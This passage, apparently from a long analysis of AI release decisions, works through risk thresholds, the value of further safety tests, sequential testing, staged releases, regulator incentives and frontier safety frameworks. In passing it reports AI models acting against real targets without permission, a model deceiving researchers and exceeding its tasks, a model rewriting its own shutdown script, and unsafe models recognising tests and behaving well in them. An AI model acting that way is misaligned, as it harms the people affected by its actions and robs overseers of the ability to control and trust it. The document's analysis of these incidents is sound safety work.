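The UK AI Security Institute had meanwhile run one security challenge 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access. In ten runs, models acted against real targets without permission, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, identifies this test as the main reason for the higher rating. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts.

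Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. The commentary calls this a "precautionary bump" that the company did not think its formal reasoning required.

Ord and colleagues' formula shows how this could be consistent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 0.1% if the argument is sound and 5% if it is not. With 99% confidence in the argument, the total risk is about 0.15%. If the incidents reduce that confidence to 90%, the total rises to about 0.59%, roughly four times as high, even though the argument still supports a risk of 0.1%.

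If Anthropic had reasoned this way, the higher rating would be the result of a calculation rather than a compromise. But without numbers for Anthropic's confidence in the argument, or for the risk if the argument is wrong, readers can't tell whether "low" is the right size of adjustment or a convenient word between "very low" and a critic's estimate.

Another rating in the same report rose for a more specific reason, and readers can see which premise failed. Anthropic found that from May 2025 to April 2026 it had handled all traffic from its human-feedback vendors without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. So it retroactively raised its February rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

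### Two reviews of the August rating

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that there was enough uncertainty to rule out "very low", and was inclined to call the risk "medium". He also denied that Anthropic's argument supported "very low". Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately created misalignment is low, and the total risk can't be very low if one part of it is low. This objection seems correct unless "low" means something different in Claim 8 than in the overall rating, and Mowshowitz doubted that the words had strict definitions.

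Reading the argument made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected a stronger one. This was reasonable, because a developer has a strong incentive to present her best arguments. If they are weaker than a reader expected, the reader should think the risk is somewhat higher, even if each argument is slight evidence that the risk is low.

Mowshowitz accepted Claim 3 on Anthropic's definitions, but thought the company underestimated how much a model's awareness of being tested could weaken the alignment assessment. He also questioned Claim 6, that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. He argued that if Anthropic had missed misalignment that affected most of a model's behaviour, it would misunderstand the model so badly that it probably would not have prevented the harm either.

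The same objection applies to any decision-maker's fallback risk. She should not simply reuse the figure that seemed reasonable while she trusted the safety case.

METR, which had reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, also reviewed this part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments but changed none of its conclusions.

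A review with so little access can't check whether the evidence is complete. That matters here because the rating rose after incidents that Anthropic was still investigating. METR had much more access for its later review of another section, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In that review, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought an early warning threshold might already have been crossed.

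### What changed after the rating

A higher estimate changes a decision only if it crosses a threshold. With the invented figures above, a rise from 0.15% to 0.59% would change the decision from release to hold only for loss ratios between about 170 and 670. Ratios in that range are plausible when the possible harm is a catastrophe, so the change from "very low" to "low" could matter a great deal.

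There is little sign that the new rating itself changed a release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. The company had no plans to release Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but it told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory models it had never intended to release. Anthropic at first limited internal use of Model 2 to places with better controls, but this precaution came from a separate review before wider internal use.

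On 31 August, Anthropic described a month of changes to security and alignment after the incidents, which it blamed partly on its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. These measures have real drawbacks, but the incidents would have been a reason to accept them even if the rating had stayed at "very low".

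Anthropic's most visible restriction concerned cyberattacks, a danger that had no rating and was not among the report's main threats. The company kept Mythos 5 from general release because tests showed it had offensive cyber abilities. It offered the same model to the public as Fable 5 only once broader safeguards were ready.

Mowshowitz wanted developers to return to "if-then" commitments, in which they decide in advance what they will do if they get a given result. For a rating in words, that would mean stating what "low" permits that "medium" does not. Anthropic could then have shown its critics what depended on the choice of word, even if they disagreed about which word was right.

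## Waiting for more evidence or releasing in part

A decision-maker can often postpone the choice while someone runs another test, or release the model to some users first, instead of releasing it to everyone or holding it back. Whether either option is better than deciding now depends on what she would learn, what would be lost by waiting, and whether having fewer users would reduce the harm.

### What another test is worth

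In the running example, the safety tests lowered the estimated risk from 20% to 7.3%. At L = 9, it is better to release, with an expected loss of 0.66 times the loss from a false hold. At L = 50, it is better to hold, with an expected loss of 0.93 on the same scale. Knowing for certain whether the model was safe would reduce the expected loss to zero, so a further test can be worth at most 0.66 at L = 9 and 0.93 at L = 50.

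The value of an imperfect test is the amount by which it lowers the expected loss. Suppose the developer could run one more test, independent of the earlier ones, that 30% of unsafe models and 95% of safe ones would pass. At L = 9, the decision-maker would release the model if it passed and hold it if it failed. Her expected loss would be:

- from false releases: 0.0732 × 0.30 × 9 ≈ 0.198
- from false holds: 0.9268 × 0.05 ≈ 0.046

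The total is 0.244, compared with 0.659 for releasing now, so the test is worth 0.415.

At L = 50 the same test is worth nothing to her, because a pass would lower the risk only to 2.4%. That is still above her threshold of about 2%, so she would hold the model whatever the result. But two such tests together are worth about 0.51 to her, because two passes would lower the risk to 0.8%. She should therefore judge a series of tests as a whole. Even a long series would be worth nothing to her if a third of the unsafe models that passed the earlier tests recognise tests and always behave well in them, because no number of further passes would then bring the risk below about 2.6%.

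Pauker and Kassirer's two testing thresholds mark the range of probabilities in which a test can change the decision. For this test, the range is 0.8% to 26% at L = 9 and 0.14% to 6% at L = 50. At L = 9, both original estimates, 1% and 20%, are inside the range. Two people who disagree about release could therefore agree to run the test if it cost almost nothing. They would still disagree about its value, which is 0.22 for someone who believes the base rate and only 0.01 for someone who believes the safety case.

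The main drawback of a test may be the delay. Waiting causes a loss only if the model is safe and passes, which happens about 88% of the time here (0.927 × 0.95), since a model that fails is never released. At L = 9, the test is worth running if the loss from the delay is less than 0.47 (0.415/0.88) of the loss from a false hold. For a model that would be useful for a year, the limit is a delay of between five and six months. Someone with L = 50 would hold the model anyway, so she loses nothing extra by waiting and only has to ask whether the tests could ever persuade her to release it.

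Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, calculated when gathering more evidence is worthwhile for materials and chemicals, using data where the right answers could be checked. In one materials database, they used predictions of a compound's energy to decide whether its band gap, a different property, exceeded a limit. Deciding immediately gave the wrong answer for 20.3% of the materials. Deciding only the clearest 2.5% of cases immediately and looking up the band gap for the rest reduced this to 0.13%. The measurements were worthwhile if each cost less than 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision. In a toxicology dataset, deciding immediately was wrong only 1.19% of the time, so a measurement had to cost less than 1.18% of the cost of a wrong decision to be worthwhile.

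These measurements settled the question, which a safety test rarely does, so the percentages are closer to the value of perfect knowledge than to that of a typical AI test. Another of their findings applies better to AI tests. In a simulation where the benchmark missed much of what mattered, even error-free results could settle only 45.4% of cases. Adding more prompts of a kind that a model recognises has a similar limit.

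### When to stop testing

A developer can stop testing a model as soon as the evidence is strong enough, instead of fixing the length of the test in advance. Wald worked out how to do this during the Second World War, and his method reduced the number of items that inspectors of military supplies had to test. After each result, the tester calculates the likelihood ratio for all the results so far. She releases the model if the ratio falls to a lower boundary, holds it if the ratio rises to an upper one, and keeps testing if it is between the two.

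Suppose the boundaries are 1/20 and 20. Any series of results that leads to release is then at most one-twentieth as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. Adding up the probabilities of all such series shows that the false-release rate is at most 5%. By the same argument, the false-hold rate is also at most 5%. Wald's boundaries for these error rates were slightly closer together, which shortens the test but makes the 5% limits approximate.

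As in an earlier example, suppose an unsafe model responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 100 and a safe one to 1 in 1,000. Each harmless response multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each harmful one multiplies it by 10. The rule is then:

| Harmful responses so far | Release at prompt | Hold if the latest harmful response came by prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 332 | – |
| 1 | 587 | Never |
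| 2 | 842 | 179 |
| 3 | 1,098 | 435 |

A single harmful response is never enough to hold the model, but it adds about 255 prompts to the testing needed before release. On average, the test takes about 420 prompts for a safe model and 250 for an unsafe one, while a fixed-length test with similar error rates takes about 630. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates can use fewer prompts on average for either kind of model.

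Wald's lower boundary also works if a developer keeps testing until her model passes, because the likelihood ratio includes every bad result along with the good ones. Even if she ignored the upper boundary, at most 5% of unsafe models would ever reach the lower boundary of 1/20. But the method doesn't make rare harms easy to find. If both harm rates were 100 times lower, release would require at least about 33,000 prompts. The method also relies on the prompts being independent.

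### Releasing to a share of users

The economist Charles Manski studied a planner choosing between an established treatment and a new one without knowing which is better. He found that if she wants to minimise her largest possible regret, she should often give the new treatment to some patients and the old one to the rest. He called this diversification, by analogy with investing.

For an AI model, suppose the developer releases it to a share d of users, and that both the harm and the benefit are proportional to d. As before, the probability of its being unsafe lies between a and b, with the release threshold p* somewhere in that range. A partial release has a share of the largest regret from a full release and a share of the largest regret from a full hold:

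- largest regret if the probability is above p*: d × (1 + L)(b − p*)
- largest regret if the probability is below p*: (1 − d) × (1 + L)(p* − a)

The first rises with d and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Solving for d gives

d = (p* − a)/(b − a)

With a range from 1% to 20%, the released share is 0.09/0.19, or about 47%, at L = 9, and 0.0096/0.19, or about 5%, at L = 50. At L = 9, the partial release has a largest regret of 0.47, compared with 0.90 for holding and 1.0 for releasing to everyone. At L = 50, it lowers the largest regret only slightly, from 0.49 for holding to 0.47.

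The released share depends on L, unlike an average of the two estimates. It also changes with evidence that both sides accept. The safety tests lower the range to 0.3–7.3%, so someone with L = 9 should then release the model to everyone, and someone with L = 50 should release it to about 23% of users.

Diversifying by releasing the model to some users but not others makes sense only for a decision-maker who has no single probability. If she accepts 7.3% as the probability, each user she adds changes her expected loss by the same amount, so she should release the model to all users at L = 9 and to none at L = 50.

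Even so, the developer may have good reason to release the model to some users first, to learn from them. A benchmark of 100,000 prompts could easily miss a fault that appears in 1 conversation in 100,000, but a million real conversations would contain about ten cases on average. If she monitors those conversations well enough to notice the fault, she can fix it or withdraw the model before most people have used it. This is the usual argument for a staged release, in which each stage goes ahead only if the previous one went well.

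### When a small release is not a safe one

The formula fails if releasing to fewer users does not reduce the harm. If one user with a biological weapon could do all the harm, and that user is sure to be among the first to get access, then releasing to 47% of users keeps all of the harm and loses 53% of the benefit. That is worse than releasing to everyone, whatever the probability of harm.

The harm can also shrink faster than the number of users if the developer chooses the users carefully. Suppose she releases the model only to vetted organisations that would account for 10% of its total benefit and 1% of its expected harm. At a risk of 7.3% and L = 50, the expected benefit is 0.093 units and the expected harm is 0.037, so she should go ahead. Releasing it to a random 10% of users would be a mistake because the expected harm would exceed the benefit.

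OpenAI did something similar with Astra, which it found had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. While it tested the model further in August, it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI then released Astra first to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to paying customers within days. It kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

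The August delay seems to have produced useful evidence, because the finding gave OpenAI a reason to restrict those abilities. If the first stage lasted only a few days, OpenAI could not have learned much from it about the general public's use of the model.

A staged release also depends on the developer being able to stop it. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed publishing a model's weights for the second time that summer, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. Chief executive Sam Altman wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post quoted by The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

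When a developer such as China's DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, the first download is in effect the full release. The developer can still offer the model as an online service first and publish the weights later. But evidence from the service will be incomplete, because people with the weights can remove safeguards that users of the service cannot.

Early users may differ from later ones in ways that hide the danger. Vetted companies are unlikely to attack the model's safeguards, and people who plan to misuse it may wait until everyone has access. If a tenth of general users would attempt something harmful but only 1 in 1,000 early users would, a million early conversations contain about as many attempts as 10,000 later ones, assuming everyone uses the model equally often. The developer can partly correct for this by paying experts to attack the model during the first stage.

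### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be much better at working without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to press reports summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

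More testing of GPT-6.1 Astra would probably not have been worth much. In the running example, 30% of unsafe models and 95% of safe models pass the test, so failing it raises a model's probability of being unsafe from 20% to 78%. Later evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 0.03 to bring that probability below 10%. Few tests are that strong, and a developer who looked for one after a bad result might be looking for an excuse to release.

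It made more sense to use the time to produce a better model. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and customers could still use GPT-6 Astra until then. If we count the loss from a false hold as roughly a month's access to an improved model, that loss was small and L was correspondingly high. The decision therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would hold a model if it had no replacement on the way.

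When a developer replaces a model that failed a safety test, a pass by the new version can be weaker evidence that it is safe. If 5% of unsafe models pass a test and the developer tries three unsafe versions, there is a 14% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are independent. The problem is worse if the developer trains each version to pass the test that the previous one failed, because this may remove the visible behaviour without removing its cause. Using new tests for each version would reduce this risk.

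### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted it. Amodei said the delay would continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. According to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), Anthropic also paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

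Anthropic could use the six weeks to improve protection for the next model's weights and to try better training methods on smaller or existing models, but it can't get direct evidence about the next model until that model exists. These improvements would lower the probability that the new model is unsafe, even before anyone tests it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI has a fixed, random chance of disaster and argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices. The value-of-information calculation leaves this benefit out because it treats the risk as something a delay can reveal but not reduce.

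Outsiders will find it hard to judge how far the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. In that case the delay would have set it back much less.

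The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the postponement. It is short because Anthropic's other research, and so most progress, continues during the six weeks. This estimate is consistent with Amodei's, since a company can lose six weeks of a race even if the world gains only a few days to prepare. But the few days don't reflect the delay's full benefit if Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its weights.

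Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Two weeks is long enough to run large automated tests on the new model and for experts to make some attempts to draw out bad behaviour, but too short for the kind of long laboratory trial whose results Anthropic had found ambiguous, or for the weeks of public use that made METR more confident about Opus 4.6.

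The value of waiting for evidence depends on what would happen after a bad result. The commitment quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, specifies a number of days, not a result that the model must achieve. If Anthropic would start using the model on day 15 regardless, the tests could not change that decision. Wald's method suggests a better commitment, in which the company waits until the evidence reaches a boundary it set in advance.

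The wait may still be useful for slowing AI development. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout a rapid acceleration of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Lifland recommends a longer one.

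Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he likens the wait to slowing down to 85. The objection is strong if the danger is an uncontrolled acceleration of AI research, because a wait that ends on schedule does little to prevent it.

### Do AI models look before they act?

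As developers give AI models more unsupervised work, the models will sometimes have to decide whether to look for more evidence. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model played a professional about to deploy a system, in fields such as healthcare and fraud detection, and could either inspect a safety report or deploy immediately. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing.

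Tafveez varied the probability that there was a problem, how serious it would be, and the cost of looking. Severity had a much larger effect than probability:

| Model | Inspections, negligible to high severity | Inspections, 10% to 70% probability |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% to nearly 100% | 60% to 74% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% |
| Opus 4.8 | 85% to nearly 100% | Nearly 100% throughout |

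If every problem would cause a failure, looking avoids a loss of 150 points whenever there is a problem, so it is worth 15 points when the probability of a problem is 10% and 105 points when it is 70%. The numerical penalties for looking were 0, 10, 30 and 60 points. A model that maximised its expected score would therefore look in half of these cases at 10% and in all of them at 70%, a rise of 50 percentage points. The largest rise that Tafveez found was 21 percentage points.

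The models may have reasoned better than this suggests. The negligible problem was a documentation error that affected nobody, so it should not have caused a failure. If only medium and high-severity problems caused failures, the expected rise would be about 25 points, not far from Sonnet's 21. Severity changed the kind of harm as well as its size, since the most serious problem was bias against a protected group.

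Tafveez took cases in which a model had deployed without looking, then changed one fact at a time. Raising the probability to 70% led GPT-5.5 to look in 19% of these cases, o3 in 9% and Sonnet in 30%, but Opus in 66%. Raising the severity changed the decision in 79% to 100% of cases. More than 90% of Sonnet's explanations mentioned the higher probability, including many where it still did not look.

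The models also looked much less often when looking carried a penalty. In a smaller set of 50 scenarios, chosen partly because the models had been sensitive to how the evidence was presented, all four always looked when there was no penalty. When looking lost them 60 points, Opus looked 72% of the time, GPT-5.5 33%, Sonnet 32% and o3 18%. A developer who relies on models to check their own work should therefore keep the penalty for checking low or make checks compulsory, and should not treat an expected-value explanation as proof that the model weighed the probability.

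## Who sets the error rates

The loss table in the running example includes every loss, whoever suffers it, but actual decision-makers bear only some of these losses. Most of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people other than its developer, and a regulator who holds back a safe model doesn't bear the loss to people who would have benefited from using it. A developer and a regulator can therefore agree on the probability that a model is unsafe and still choose very different thresholds.

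### Private and public loss ratios

Suppose a false release would do the public 50 times as much harm as a false hold, but the developer would bear only 5% of the harm from a false release, through lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation. If she bears the whole loss from a false hold, her loss ratio is 50 × 0.05, or 2.5. Her threshold is then 1/3.5, or about 29%, instead of about 2%.

A company worth $50 billion can pay for at most 5% of a disaster that costs $1 trillion, even if it has good intentions and the courts are strong.

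The developer usually bears only part of the cost of a false hold too, because users get much of the benefit of a safe model. In general,

private loss ratio = public loss ratio × (share of the harm she bears ÷ share of the benefit she receives)

If she receives 20% of the benefit, her ratio is 2.5/0.20 = 12.5 and her threshold is about 7%. If she received only 5%, her ratio would be 50, the same as the public's.

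Competition raises her threshold again. If customers switch to a rival's similar model while she holds hers, and some never return, her loss from a false hold might rise from 0.2 units to 1, which would lower her ratio to 2.5 again. The public's ratio would, if anything, rise above 50, because a hold harms users less when they can get something similar elsewhere.

Regulators have a reason to err in the other direction. An accident has victims who can complain, while people who would have benefited from a withheld product may never know it. The economist Milton Friedman made this argument about drug regulators. If a regulator gets the full blame for a false release but only a tenth of the blame for a false hold, her ratio is 500 and her threshold is about 0.2%.

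| Decision-maker | Loss ratio | Threshold | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who bears 5% of the harm and all of the cost of a hold | 2.5 | 29% | Release | Release |
| Someone who counts every loss | 50 | 2% | Release | Hold |
| Regulator who gets a tenth of the blame for a false hold | 500 | 0.2% | Hold | Hold |

With these invented shares, the developer would release the model and the regulator would hold it back, whether they believed the base rate or the safety case. Choosing between the two estimates would change the decision only for someone who counts every loss.

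The FDA study found that the usual limit on false approvals is too strict for most diseases, which fits this account of regulators. But regulators aren't always too cautious. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. Patient groups had campaigned for it, so the benefits of approval had visible supporters. An AI company can also lobby for a model's release, and its customers may join in.

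### Why a threshold changes who applies

When applicants know something about their own products, the share of submitted models that are unsafe depends partly on the threshold, because a lenient test attracts applicants whom a strict one would have deterred. The calculations so far have treated that share as fixed.

The economist Aleksey Tetenov worked out how strict a test must be to put off the bad ones. In *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016), a company knows whether its product is any good, but the regulator does not. The company must pay for a trial before it can apply. If its product is bad, running the trial is worthwhile only when

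chance of approval × gain from approval > cost of the trial

The regulator can therefore keep all bad products away by setting the false-approval rate just below the cost of the trial divided by the gain from approval. If a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $100 million, any rate below 10% is enough. The regulator doesn't need a base rate or a loss ratio to calculate this limit.

*Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) calculates an error rate of 14.9% for an average drug by dividing the $119.2 million cost of the final stage of trials by an estimated profit of $802 million. The profit estimate is the average research spending per approved drug, which another study had found to be about equal to profit. The best-selling tenth of drugs have sales 5.5 times the average, so their error rate is only 2.7%.

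Deterrence differs from the earlier reasons for a strict test. Tetenov notes that a regulator using minimax regret would have to weigh losses from bad approvals 102 times as heavily as forgone gains to justify the conventional 5% limit. Deterrence justifies that limit without any such weighting, as long as the gain from approval is no more than 20 times the cost of a trial.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), by Bates, Jordan and colleagues, gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million and the regulator approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect only $5 million from a $10 million trial, so it doesn't apply, and every approved drug is effective.

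If approval is worth $1 billion, a 5% chance of approval is worth $50 million to the same company, so it applies. Suppose there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one. On average, the regulator approves 20 × 0.05 = 1 ineffective drug for every 0.8 effective ones, so 1/1.8, or 56%, of approved drugs are ineffective. The test has the same error rates in both cases. Lowering the false-approval rate to 0.5% would again make the trial cost more than the company could expect to earn from it, so companies with ineffective drugs would stop applying.

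Bates and colleagues criticise the FDA study for leaving this effect out. At the 27.9% false-approval rate the study recommended for pancreatic cancer drugs, a company that could run a trial for $50 million would profit on average from testing a useless drug if approval were worth more than about $180 million. Many more useless drugs might then enter trials, and the study's assumption that a drug has an even chance of working would no longer hold.

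A base rate for AI models has the same problem. If a regulator relaxes a test because few past applicants were unsafe, more of the next applicants may be unsafe. She can't easily check this in advance because, as Tetenov points out, nobody observes the proposals that the existing test deterred.

### Good applicants who stay away

A strict test also puts off some applicants with good products. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), companies choose whether to run a trial and how large to make it, and the regulator counts an effective product that nobody submits as an error. The deterrent effect matters most for products that would earn little, such as drugs for rare diseases. Hossain and colleagues find that the usual 5% limit suits the median revenue in three major drug categories, which suggests it may be too strict for drugs that earn much less.

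Tetenov likewise finds that a regulator who has a base rate should be somewhat more lenient than full deterrence requires, accepting some slightly harmful proposals to approve more good ones. If almost all possible proposals are bad, the regulator's best rule approaches the fully deterrent one.

Bates and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no decision with a limit on earnings that rises with the evidence. The limit is the cost of the trial multiplied by how many times more likely the results are from a good product than from a bad one. Suppose an AI developer pays $10 million for four independent tests, each of which 30% of unsafe models and 95% of safe ones would pass. A model that passes all four could earn up to $10 million × (0.95/0.30)⁴, or about $1 billion. Averaged over all possible results, the limit for an unsafe model is $10 million, the same as the cost of the tests, so a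 developer who knew that her model was unsafe could not expect to make a profit.

This resembles a staged release and has the same weakness. Limiting a developer's profit doesn't limit the damage one user could do with a biological weapon.

### What would deter an AI developer

A developer has usually paid to build the model before the final safety tests begin, so only the cost of the tests could deter her from seeking release. If the tests cost $5 million and release is worth $1 billion, deterring a developer who knows her model is unsafe requires a false-release rate below 0.5%. A 5% cap like the one discussed earlier would not deter her. Free government testing would make deterrence harder still, since applying would cost her almost nothing.

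Liability helps because it reduces the gain from releasing an unsafe model without reducing the gain from a safe one. If the developer expected to pay $900 million in damages after a false release, she would gain only $100 million from it, and a false-release rate just below 5% would be enough to deter her. Raising the price of the tests to $50 million would have the same effect on unsafe models, but it would also discourage developers of safe ones.

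The theory assumes that applicants know more about their own products than most AI developers know about theirs. A drug company may be fairly sure its drug doesn't work, while a developer with a 1% estimate and a 20% base rate may not know whether her model is unsafe. Tetenov shows that, under some further assumptions, the same error rate deters applicants who are unsure but whose proposals would do harm on average. Bates and colleagues acknowledge leaving out lawsuits, reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs, which also discourage bad applications.

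### Rules that state a number

The companies that develop frontier AI models have mostly set their own limits, and few of these are numerical. One that is numerical is the limit mentioned at the start, which xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set in its August 2025 framework. Under that limit, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries.

A 5% answer rate could be strict or lax, depending on the queries. If each rephrasing of a dangerous question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 versions would have a better than even chance of getting one. If the 5% already included experts' best attempts to get around the safeguards, the rate would be much more reassuring. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post, objects that xAI did not say which it meant.

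The framework also required a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure. A model that lied in 49% of cases would meet this limit. It seems unlikely that anyone derived the limit from a loss ratio.

xAI has published two new frameworks since, in December 2025 and June 2026. Stating a number also did little for its reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, and its highest grade to Anthropic, which describes its risks in words.

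### DeepSeek's moving reference point

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will approve online services and the publication of weights separately, so a model may qualify for one but not the other.

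There is good reason for this. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the company's filters on and 40% with them off. People who download the weights don't get the filters, so 40% is the relevant figure for them.

Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes how DeepSeek will sort models into three tiers for each kind of risk:

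| Tier | Compared with other models | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Allowed |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading closed models | Stricter safeguards, tests without filters and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A recorded safety margin between the remaining risk and a "red line" |

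None of these conditions is a probability. DeepSeek has not said how large the safety margin must be, and it will record the margin internally.

The tiers also depend on what other companies release. If a rival published the weights of a stronger model, a DeepSeek model could move from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. This makes some sense, because withholding a model prevents little harm if people can already download a more dangerous one. But a rival's decision to release a model doesn't show that doing so was safe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warns that this could lower standards across the industry. DeepSeek's plan to record each model's cumulative contribution to risk, as well as its marginal contribution, could help if it affects decisions.

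### Laws that leave the threshold to the developer

Some laws set numerical limits on hazards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of children's products in the United States, whose accessible parts may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead. A laboratory can measure lead the same way in every product, but nobody has a comparable measurement for the risk from an AI model. The main laws and codes on frontier AI don't state a maximum probability of harm.

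| Rule | What the developer must do | Who chooses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Define and justify measurable criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin | Developer |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | Developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish a safety framework and, from 2028, undergo yearly independent audits | Developer |

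The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, is the most specific of these. Developers who sign it must define levels of risk in measurable terms, say which levels they will accept, and leave a margin for errors in their tests and safeguards. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the EU's AI Act.

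The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A developer could base it on past errors. For example, a careful analysis would have underestimated the Shuttle's risk before Challenger by a factor of about five. A developer with L = 50 who expected the same error would divide her 2% threshold by five and release a model only if the risk estimate in the safety case was below 0.4%, so the running example's 1% would be too high. But if her estimate already allowed for the chance that the safety case was wrong, this margin would count the same doubt twice.

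California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the developer. The law doesn't specify what standards a framework must contain, but it requires a company to follow the framework it publishes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a later Carnegie report, says that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management because they have much of the expertise, and that it gives government bodies the power to check the companies' claims.

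The New York and Illinois laws follow a similar model and take effect at the start of 2027. The Illinois law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

These laws can make developers keep their promises, but they also give developers a reason to make vague ones. A regulator can show that a developer broke its rule against releasing a model with more than a 2% chance of being unsafe, but a violation is hard to prove if the rule only says that the risk must be "acceptable". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of 12 companies, and all of them got less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Under SB 53, the fine for a company that breaks its own framework is at most $1 million per violation, which is small if it expects to earn hundreds of millions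 from a release.

An auditor can't easily fix this, because she needs a clear standard to audit against. It would help if the laws required each developer to publish a probability or a loss ratio, even one the developer chose. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice. Few companies state such figures, so it isn't surprising that the laws don't require them.

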